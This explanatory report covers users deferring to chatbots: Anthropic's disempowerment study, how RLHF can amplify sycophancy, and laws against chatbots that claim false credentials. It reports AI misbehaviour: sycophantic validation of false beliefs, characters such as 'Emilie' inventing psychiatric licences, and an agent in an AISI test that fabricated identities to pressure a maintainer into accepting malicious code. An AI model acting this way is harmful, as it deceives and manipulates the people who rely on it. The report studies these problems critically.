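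Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really hers, or her actions don't fit her values. The researchers could seldom tell a person's values from a transcript, so they mostly rated the *potential* for these harms.

*Reality distortion potential* arises when the chatbot might give someone a false picture of the world, for example by agreeing that the government is plotting against them.

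*Value judgement distortion potential* arises when she lets the chatbot decide what is right, or whether she is a good person.

*Action distortion potential* arises when users hand a chatbot decisions or actions that involve their values. For example, some users repeatedly had Claude write messages to a romantic interest, and apparently sent them word for word.

The other four scales measure "amplifying factors", which the researchers expected to make harm more likely without being harmful in themselves. These are authority projection, emotional attachment to the chatbot, dependence on it to get through the day, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis.

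### What counts as authority projection

Under the rating instructions, a user's statement about their position relative to the chatbot counts as authority projection if it amounts to "your judgment supersedes mine".

| Level | How the user treats the chatbot | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | As a tool or an equal | Rejects a suggestion and explains why |
| Mild | As a superior now and then, on particular subjects | Says it knows more about nutrition and follows its advice |
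| Moderate | Regularly as having better judgement than her own | Keeps saying that it is always right |
| Severe | As a master, parent or god | Calls herself its servant and asks for its blessing before acting |

In one group of severe cases, users called Claude "Master", "owner" or "guru" and described themselves as its property or pet. They asked permission for basic things such as eating and sleeping, and surrendered their judgement about relationships, money and physical safety with phrases such as "you know better than me". Some asked Claude to command or punish them. Users in another group addressed it as a goddess or the Archangel Michael, and treated what it said about their soul's mission as guidance that needed no checking. A third group called it "Daddy", "Mommy" or "husband".

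In the moderate cases, users called Claude "Sensei" or "boss", and some said they would carry out whatever it decided, but many still corrected its errors or rejected some of its advice. Across the moderate and severe cases combined, users most often treated Claude as an expert, mentor or adviser.

Some of this was probably play. The summaries mention creative role-play, and one of the names users gave Claude was Nyarlathotep, a god from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. A user who begs such a character for guidance may know she is writing fiction.

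The instructions also leave out much of what most people would call deference. Someone who asks Claude for a decision twenty times but never says its judgement is better than hers gets no rating for authority projection, though she may get one for dependence or action distortion. The care-home resident who asks a robot whether she may sit in the garden would probably not count either, unless she also said that the robot knew best. The study therefore measures deference that users state better than deference they show only by habitually asking permission.

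### How common was it?

The table combines the rates for all seven scales in Anthropic's summary of the study. Some are approximate readings from a chart.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
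| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Dependence | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe authority projection was the rarest of the severe amplifying factors, occurring in one in 3,900 conversations, or about 385 of the 1.5 million. At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 26,000 severe cases a day.

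Oddly, severe cases were more than twice as common as moderate ones, though they were rarer on every other scale. Perhaps words such as "Master" were enough on their own to trigger a severe rating. A less likely explanation is that people who submit to a chatbot tend to do so wholeheartedly.

Some of the cases were certainly mistakes. In the second most common type among the 539 moderate and severe conversations that the researchers sorted by role, the *user* was the superior and had Claude call him "Master". Under the instructions, such conversations should score "none". One summary of severe cases also mentions 15 to 20 that contained comments such as "Problem solved, my master" in computer code or in the AI's replies, where the chatbot seems to be servile rather than the user.

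When the researchers compared Opus's ratings with a person's, the two matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. Authority projection was among the scales with the most exact matches. But the check covered 350 ratings of only 50 conversations, which is too few to show how often Opus reports a rare case that isn't there. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating to 1 in 700 of the conversations it read, those errors would account for about 157 of the 385 severe ratings. The figure of 1 in 3,900 is therefore best taken as a rough indication that explicit submission is rare.

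### Does harm go with it?

Conversations with more severe amplifying factors generally had more potential for harm. The rate of moderate or severe potential for harm rose steadily with each level of dependence and of vulnerability. The rate was also higher with more severe authority projection, though the paper doesn't specifically report a steady rise there.

Some conversations also showed signs that harm had already happened. In about 0.048% of all conversations (roughly 720), users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had confronted supposed conspirators or ended relationships because of it. In 0.018% (roughly 270), users had taken actions that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a message Claude drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, these signs were more common when each amplifying factor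 was more severe, and they were most strongly linked to authority projection and attachment.

Part of this link may come from the rating scheme. The same model rates both authority projection and value judgement distortion potential, and one sentence can be evidence of both, such as a user writing that she trusts only Claude's ethical guidance. It is also uncertain what causes what. A person in a crisis might submit to a chatbot and also act rashly, without the submission causing the rashness.

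An experiment could test whether a chatbot does harm by accepting a title such as "guru" from its users. The chatbot would accept or politely decline the title at random, then give everybody the same mixture of right and wrong advice. Accepting the title would be harmful if it made people follow more of the wrong advice but no more of the right advice.

### Deference without disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues distinguish deference from disempowerment. Children defer to their parents, patients treat doctors as authorities, and some adults choose relationships in which they give up authority. Deference becomes disempowering when it leaves a person with false beliefs or values taken from someone else, or leads her to act in ways that don't fit her own values.

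Someone learning Japanese might call a chatbot "Sensei" and accept all its corrections. If the corrections are right, she learns more Japanese, which is what she wanted. But if she then asks Sensei whether to leave her husband, and leaves because it said so, she may have acted on its idea of what a marriage should be instead of hers, even if it described her marriage accurately.

Calibrated distrust is hard to define for advice about a marriage, because there is no known right answer. Moderate or severe potential for harm was most common in such conversations, reaching about 8% for those about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% for those about software development.

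The users in these conversations mostly sought the chatbot's judgement without being pushed to. They asked "what should I do" and "am I wrong", got a definite answer and seldom argued with it. Anthropic concludes that Claude needs to be less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree), but that users also need to learn to recognise when they are giving up their judgement. The study didn't test whether such education works.

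### Users approved of the riskier conversations

Claude's users can rate it with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same scales to more than 500,000 conversations with such ratings, from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs up than the baseline, for all three kinds of harm. (This comparison was about the three harms, not authority projection itself.)

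The reported patterns are consistent across subject areas, so the baseline can't be low mainly because of technical conversations, where people give a thumbs down when code doesn't run.

People who dislike a chatbot's verdicts may also stop asking for them. The scales for value judgements and actions score repeated requests higher, so conversations with high scores tend to come from people who were satisfied enough to come back. The data also don't show how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Still, the finding makes it unlikely that users find these conversations obviously unpleasant.

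Among conversations with signs of actual harm, those in which users had acted against their own values got fewer thumbs up than the baseline, but those in which users had adopted false beliefs still got more. This makes sense because users who regret a message know that something went wrong, while users who now believe in a conspiracy think the chatbot helped them discover it.

People who notice sycophancy seem to like it less. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed users' discussions of sycophancy in ChatGPT and found that about 10% were positive about it. Some users complained that ChatGPT's feedback was worthless because it would validate any position. But people who post about sycophancy have already recognised it, and a user who has just received a pleasing answer may not have.

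### How training on approval could reward a chatbot for accepting authority

Suppose a user writes, "You know best. Should I leave him?" The chatbot could reply "Yes, leave him", or ask what she would need from him to want to stay. She may prefer the first reply at the time because it spares her a hard decision. If leaving turns out badly, she finds out weeks later, when nobody asks her to rate the reply.

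Developers can turn such preferences into training through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the usual procedure. People compare pairs of replies, and a *reward model* (also called a preference model) learns to give each reply a score *r* that predicts their choices. In a common version, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is:

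P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

If 60% of people prefer the verdict, its score will be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The developer then trains the chatbot to get high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty, ideal training would change the odds of the two replies like this:

new odds = old odds × e^((*r*A − *r*B)/β)

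Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chatbot originally gave each reply half the time. With a penalty of 1, it would give the verdict 60% of the time, in line with people's preferences. With a penalty of 0.1, the odds would rise to about 58 to 1, and it would give the verdict 98% of the time. A mild preference among raters can thus lead the chatbot to give the preferred reply almost every time.

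A chatbot can learn to answer as the superior its users take it for, even without a goal of gaining authority, as long as such answers score higher in training. Users who get confident verdicts may then ask for more of them, and their approval would become further training data.

*Position* (2026), which argues for language models that serve users' well-being, makes a similar case about sycophancy. If raters reward affirmation, models learn to endorse users' beliefs when they should only be offering emotional support. The paper cites OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates as a sign that the problem is not rare. However, developers now also train models on examples generated from written rules, which could counteract the effect of raters' approval.

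### A test of a preference model

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a real preference model has this bias. They had Opus write 3,600 imaginary conversations that ended with an opening for a disempowering reply, such as a request to be told what to do. They then instructed a version of Haiku to give disempowering replies and kept the 360 conversations in which it did so most readily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of these, and Opus judged which supported disempowerment.

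The preference model was tested with *best-of-N sampling*, which keeps the highest-scoring of N replies, to see which kind of reply it scored higher. Suppose half of all replies are disempowering. If the model's scores don't depend on this, the chosen reply will be disempowering half the time, however large N is. If the model always scores disempowering replies lower, the chosen reply will be disempowering only when all N are, which for N = 4 happens 0.5⁴ or about 6% of the time. If it always scores them higher, the chosen reply will be disempowering about 94% of the time for the same N.

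The preference model in the test had been trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies. As N increased, the share of disempowering replies did not change substantially. So training on this model's scores alone would probably not remove such replies, though the result doesn't suggest that it would make them much more common. The model could still score disempowering replies higher in some conversations and lower in others, because these differences can cancel out in the average.

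How bad this is depends on what Opus counted as disempowering, which included specific advice about what to do. In one of the paper's examples of the preference model favouring such a reply, a user who hadn't eaten by one o'clock had a report due at five, laundry to do and emails to answer, and asked what to do first. Telling that person to have lunch and then write the report seems fine.

Opus also judged replies inconsistently, sometimes for no apparent reason and sometimes because one of two replies with identical advice added a phrase such as "but you know best". If a preference model learned to reward that phrase, a chatbot trained with the model might issue the same verdicts and only add a polite disclaimer.

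### An unexplained rise

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, but stayed below 10%. The timing roughly matches the release of the models Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase took several months, which wouldn't be expected if the releases were the only cause.

More people were also discussing personal subjects, but the rate rose within high-risk subjects too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started rating it.

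Better models could even, by themselves, raise the share of rated conversations that have potential for harm. If 50 of 1,000 rated conversations have that potential and 500 are complaints about basic failures, halving the complaints would raise the share from 5% to 6.7%, with the number still at 50. Sharma and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart.

### What records of other chatbots show

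These findings all come from one company's chatbot, and the company's own models rated the conversations. Each conversation was rated separately, so the study can't show whether 385 severe conversations came from 385 people or from a few dozen repeat users. Sharma and colleagues expect the rates to differ between chatbots because they behave differently and attract different users.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* covers users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. In 28.7% of 368,644 replies to checkable claims or recommendations, users asked for support for the answer or disputed it. Most users evidently don't submit to chatbots the way Claude's self-described servants do. The questioning was uneven, and in the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned about 70% or more of the answers.

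The same study used software that detected appeals to research, experts or other outside authorities in 31.9% of the chatbots' answers, although a small check suggests that about a third of these detections were wrong. Only 1.33% of the answers included a web address. Users were more likely to question an answer, rather than accept it without comment, if it appealed to an authority. This doesn't prove that the appeals made users suspicious, because chatbots may use them more on disputed subjects.

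These results measure something other than authority projection, so they neither confirm nor contradict the Claude study's rate of it. Sharma and colleagues found that users seldom pushed back in conversations with potential for harm, whereas the 28.7% is an average over all kinds of conversations.

Like the Claude study, studies of people who say a chatbot harmed them have found that chatbots validate users' distorted beliefs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots were highly sycophantic and encouraged users' sense of grandeur. Every participant had also used a chatbot that misrepresented its sentience or abilities, which could give a user a reason to treat it as a superior being. Because the researchers recruited people who reported harm, their sample can't show how common such conversations are.

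*DelusionEval* (2026) tests chatbots on 677 conversation histories drawn from the transcripts of 18 users who reported delusional spirals. Current chatbots still showed behaviours associated with those spirals, so the problem isn't confined to Claude or to old models. But the test measures only the chatbots' behaviour, so it doesn't measure authority projection by users.

Sharma and colleagues have published their rating instructions, so other researchers could make a direct comparison by applying them to WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) has already analysed a random sample of 100,000 English ones, after leaving out those tagged as explicit, adversarial or unclassifiable. A study of authority projection would do better to keep the explicit conversations and label the role-play, since users who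 call a chatbot "Master" may be especially common in such conversations. At the rate found for Claude, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 26 severe cases, few enough for people to read them all and find out how many were jokes, games or mistakes.

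## Rules on what an AI may claim and how users must be warned

Some users treat a chatbot as a superior without any prompting, and some chatbots have claimed to be licensed doctors or therapists. Legislators and AI developers have responded by banning such false claims, requiring providers to disclose that the user is dealing with an AI, warning people about overreliance, and training AI to be honest.

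### Chatbots with invented licences

In June 2025, a coalition of advocacy groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every US state about characters on Meta's AI Studio and on Character.AI, a site where users create chatbots and talk to them. The complaint, *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (Consumer Federation of America, 2025), alleged that some characters impersonated licensed therapists, gave made-up licence numbers and falsely promised confidentiality. According to TechSpot, one character that introduced itself as "a licensed CBT therapist" had exchanged 46 million messages with users.

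Pennsylvania sued Character.AI's owner on 1 May 2026. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." When he told it that he felt sad, empty and tired, it mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. He asked whether it could assess him for medication, and it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It also claimed a degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and a Pennsylvania licence, and gave an invalid licence number.

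Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April, but that doesn't show how many believed it was a psychiatrist, and many probably knew they were playing a game. The investigator also asked about the licence himself. White (2026) reported in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* that chatbots on five other sites gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted, but he sometimes had to create a doctor character first by entering a description.

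These tests therefore don't show how often chatbots volunteer a false credential, but they do show how a careful user can be misled. Someone who asks a chatbot for its licence number before taking its advice is checking its authority, as calibrated distrust requires. If the chatbot gives her a false number, she has a reason to trust it more, unless she looks the number up elsewhere.

In another case, a person's distrust did work. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cybersecurity test in which an AI agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. However many people seemed to vouch for the code, the maintainer could still examine it, whereas someone who asks Emilie about antidepressants has much less to examine.

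AISI found no resulting harm, and it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. One refusal can't show how often maintainers would catch such an attempt. AISI warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

### Banning the claim

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) addresses chatbots like Emilie by extending the state's existing bans on falsely implying a health-care licence to anyone who develops or deploys an AI that uses the forbidden titles, letters or phrases. It also bans wording that implies a licensed human is providing the AI's advice. Both bans cover the AI's advertising as well as its conversations. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, and the licensing boards can seek court orders to stop it.

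The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489* (2025) explains that the earlier law explicitly covered only individuals and corporations that misrepresented themselves. The new law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), an overview by the law firm Holland & Knight.

Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI under an older law, its Medical Practice Act, which lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof that it injured anybody. The company replies that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers. According to Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist* (2026), the company argues that a user who knows a conversation is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it.

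This seems right about users who understand and believe the disclaimer. But general disclaimers had little detectable effect on trust in most of the experiments, and a character that gives a licence number when asked contradicts the notice on the same screen. A notice that the character is fictional might work better because it is more specific than a notice that an AI can make mistakes. The New York Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would remove this defence in that state, so operators could not escape liability by telling users that they were talking to a chatbot.

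The experiments can't show how many people a ban on false credentials would protect from following wrong advice, because none of them gave a chatbot a false medical licence. In the nearest test, Winkle and colleagues found no clear effect when their robot claimed that physiotherapists had programmed it. Authoritative and medical language did seem to attract trust in other experiments, so a chatbot without a false title might keep much of its authority if it still used confident medical language.

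A better argument for banning chatbots from claiming licences is that the ban protects the value of real ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that licensed advisers are right 95% of the time and chatbots 75%. If one in three advisers who claim a licence is a chatbot, advice from "licensed" sources is right only about 88% of the time, and its advantage over advice from chatbots falls from 20 percentage points to 13. If people obey the ban, users can keep directing their doubt at the less reliable sources, even if the ban doesn't help them judge any single answer.

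A rule against claiming credentials doesn't cover an agent that gives dangerous advice without claiming one. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) describes a lawsuit over ChatGPT's advice rather than an invented title. The man alleges that ChatGPT told him he had every right to stop taking a mood stabiliser his doctor had prescribed, though the suit acknowledges that at other times it urged him to follow his doctor's orders.

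Some states have gone further and restricted what the AI does. Holland & Knight report that Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont banned AI therapy chatbots in 2026, after Illinois and Nevada adopted restrictions in 2025. Such bans don't depend on users noticing a warning, but they also remove any correct advice the chatbot would have given.

### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

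Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction begins. The rule covers both old and new products. Companies that break it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

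The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say the transparency duty is meant to help people "calibrate their trust" and avoid overreliance. One prominent notice is likely to be enough in most cases. Reminders are likely to be necessary where the risks are greater, as with health or financial advice, AI companions and users in distress. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, nor is calling the system an "assistant" or stating that it "uses LLMs".

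Providers don't have to tell people they are dealing with an AI if this is obvious, but the guidelines interpret this exception narrowly. The guidelines cover humanoid robots, and under them providers should consider older people and people with disabilities. The provider of a modern robot like Pearl therefore couldn't assume that every care-home resident would recognise it as an AI.

Disclosure helps people who think they are talking to a person, because they can't apply what they know about AI's mistakes until they know they are dealing with one. But the experiments give little reason to expect it to reduce overreliance among people who already know. Kim and colleagues' participants knew that Theta was an AI and still followed most of its wrong answers. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, participants followed a human adviser's advice about as often when they guessed that the adviser was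 an AI as when they guessed it was a person, although a comparison based on guesses is weaker than one in which researchers assign the labels.

A notice that the user is talking to an AI applies to every answer, as a general disclaimer does, so it can't show users which answers are wrong. It is also unlikely to reduce authority projection, since people who address a chatbot as their master or guide may already know that it is an AI.

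The European Commission's example of the exception for obvious cases is diagnostic tools that only trained health professionals will use. These users need no notice, but the experiment with dermatologists showed that even they can abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one.

According to the guidelines, people may stop noticing reminders ("banner blindness"), and providers should fit notices to the context. The experiments each lasted only one session, so they can't show how often a reminder should appear.

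A more informative rule in the guidelines is that agents that make bookings, negotiate or send messages should disclose whom they act for, as well as that they are AI. If an agent messages a patient about a changed prescription, it matters to her whether the message came from her clinic or from a company that sells tablets. Once she knows, she can check whether someone with the right to authorise the agent did so. However, the rule relies on the agent to identify itself, so it fails when an agent invents identities, as the one in the British test did.

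### Warning the people who oversee an AI

Article 14 of the AI Act deals with overreliance more directly, but it protects fewer people. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess borrowers, and to the people who oversee them, so it doesn't cover someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about a rash. Providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

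These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that entered into force that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Making overseers aware of automation bias is a weak remedy if it only means warning them that people trust machines too much. If an AI is right in 95% of two-option cases, a warning that lowers an overseer's acceptance rate for right answers by one percentage point must lower her rate for wrong answers by 19 points to keep her overall accuracy from falling, because right answers are 19 times as common.

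Article 14 doesn't specify how to make overseers aware, so an employer could use methods with better evidence behind them. Overseers could record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, one of the forcing functions Buçinca and colleagues tested. They could also practise on past cases and find out afterwards which of the AI's answers were wrong. Such feedback helped people resist the always-wrong adviser in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, though real systems make far fewer errors for overseers to learn from.

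An overseer's rank could matter too. A junior clerk who understands automation bias may still not dare to overrule a system that her manager has put in charge. Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Utah has tried to make an AI's assigned authority depend on its record. Holland & Knight describe a pilot in which an AI prescribes topical acne treatments. Physicians review every prescription at first, and a sample of at least 10% by the final phase. The AI can advance only if it agrees with the physicians 95% of the time and misses none of the "hard stops" that should block a prescription.

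This is better evidence than a confident manner or an impressive title, but if physicians see the AI's choice before they make their own, some of the agreement may be overreliance. The AI would then earn more authority because its overseers had deferred to it. Reviewing the smaller sample also catches fewer errors. If 50 of 1,000 prescriptions were wrong, a random tenth of the prescriptions would contain about five of the errors.

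Training the general public is harder still. Pennsylvania launched an AI Literacy Toolkit in February 2026. When the state announced its lawsuit, it reported that people had accessed the toolkit nearly 3,000 times. Character.AI, by comparison, has more than 20 million monthly users worldwide.

### What developers ask of their own models

Developers can also try to change the agent instead of the user. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document that describes the character and conduct it wants from the model and that it uses in training. The table compares the constitution with the December 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec.

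| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Being an AI | Claude must never deny it to someone who asks sincerely | The model should not lie, unless explicit instructions override this default |
| Uncertainty | Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has | The model should express doubt when that would or should affect what the user does |
| Manipulation | Claude must not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's reason | The model must not steer users towards an agenda of its own |
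| Dependence | Claude should encourage only reliance that the person would endorse on reflection | The model should support users' ties to other people and discourage isolation |
| The user's judgement | Claude should encourage independent thinking and respect people's right to make their own decisions | The model should help users to explore the evidence and reach their own conclusions |

The two documents agree on most of this, but the constitution is firmer about honesty. A business that builds on Claude can give it another name and personality, but can't make it deny being an AI when a user asks "directly and sincerely". The Model Spec's rule against lying is a default that developers or users can change with instructions, for example to allow role-play.

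The constitution also allows role-play the user has set up, so both documents require the model to work out when a user has stopped playing, which isn't easy. When Pennsylvania's investigator asked Emilie whether it was licensed in his state, he could have been adding detail to a story or deciding whether to trust it with his depression. It seems sensible to treat questions about real credentials as sincere, since a user who is only playing loses little from a true answer.

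The Model Spec is more specific about uncertainty. It ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. This fits the accuracy formula, because unnecessary hedges make people follow right advice less often. The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues supports matching the wording to the model's confidence, although the hedges can be no more informative than that confidence.

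The documents also cover somewhat different kinds of dependence. The Model Spec's section "Respect real-world ties" is mostly about loneliness and emotional reliance. The constitution covers emotional support too, but focuses more on intellectual dependence. It accepts that people may rely on a source they can't check, such as a good doctor or an encyclopaedia, as long as their trust is sensitive to how reliable the source is. This is very close to calibrated distrust, although a model can't create it alone if its users never learn which of its answers were wrong.

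There is less evidence on whether training makes a model follow such rules when users would prefer otherwise. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations from before the new constitution, so their findings can't show whether it has helped. Users' ratings are also a poor test, because a thumbs up doesn't show whether the user would, on reflection, endorse relying on the model.

A developer can test whether its model denies being an AI by asking it thousands of times. To find out whether the rules protect users' judgement, it would have to give people both correct and incorrect advice from versions of the model trained with and without the rules, and record how often people followed the correct and the incorrect advice.
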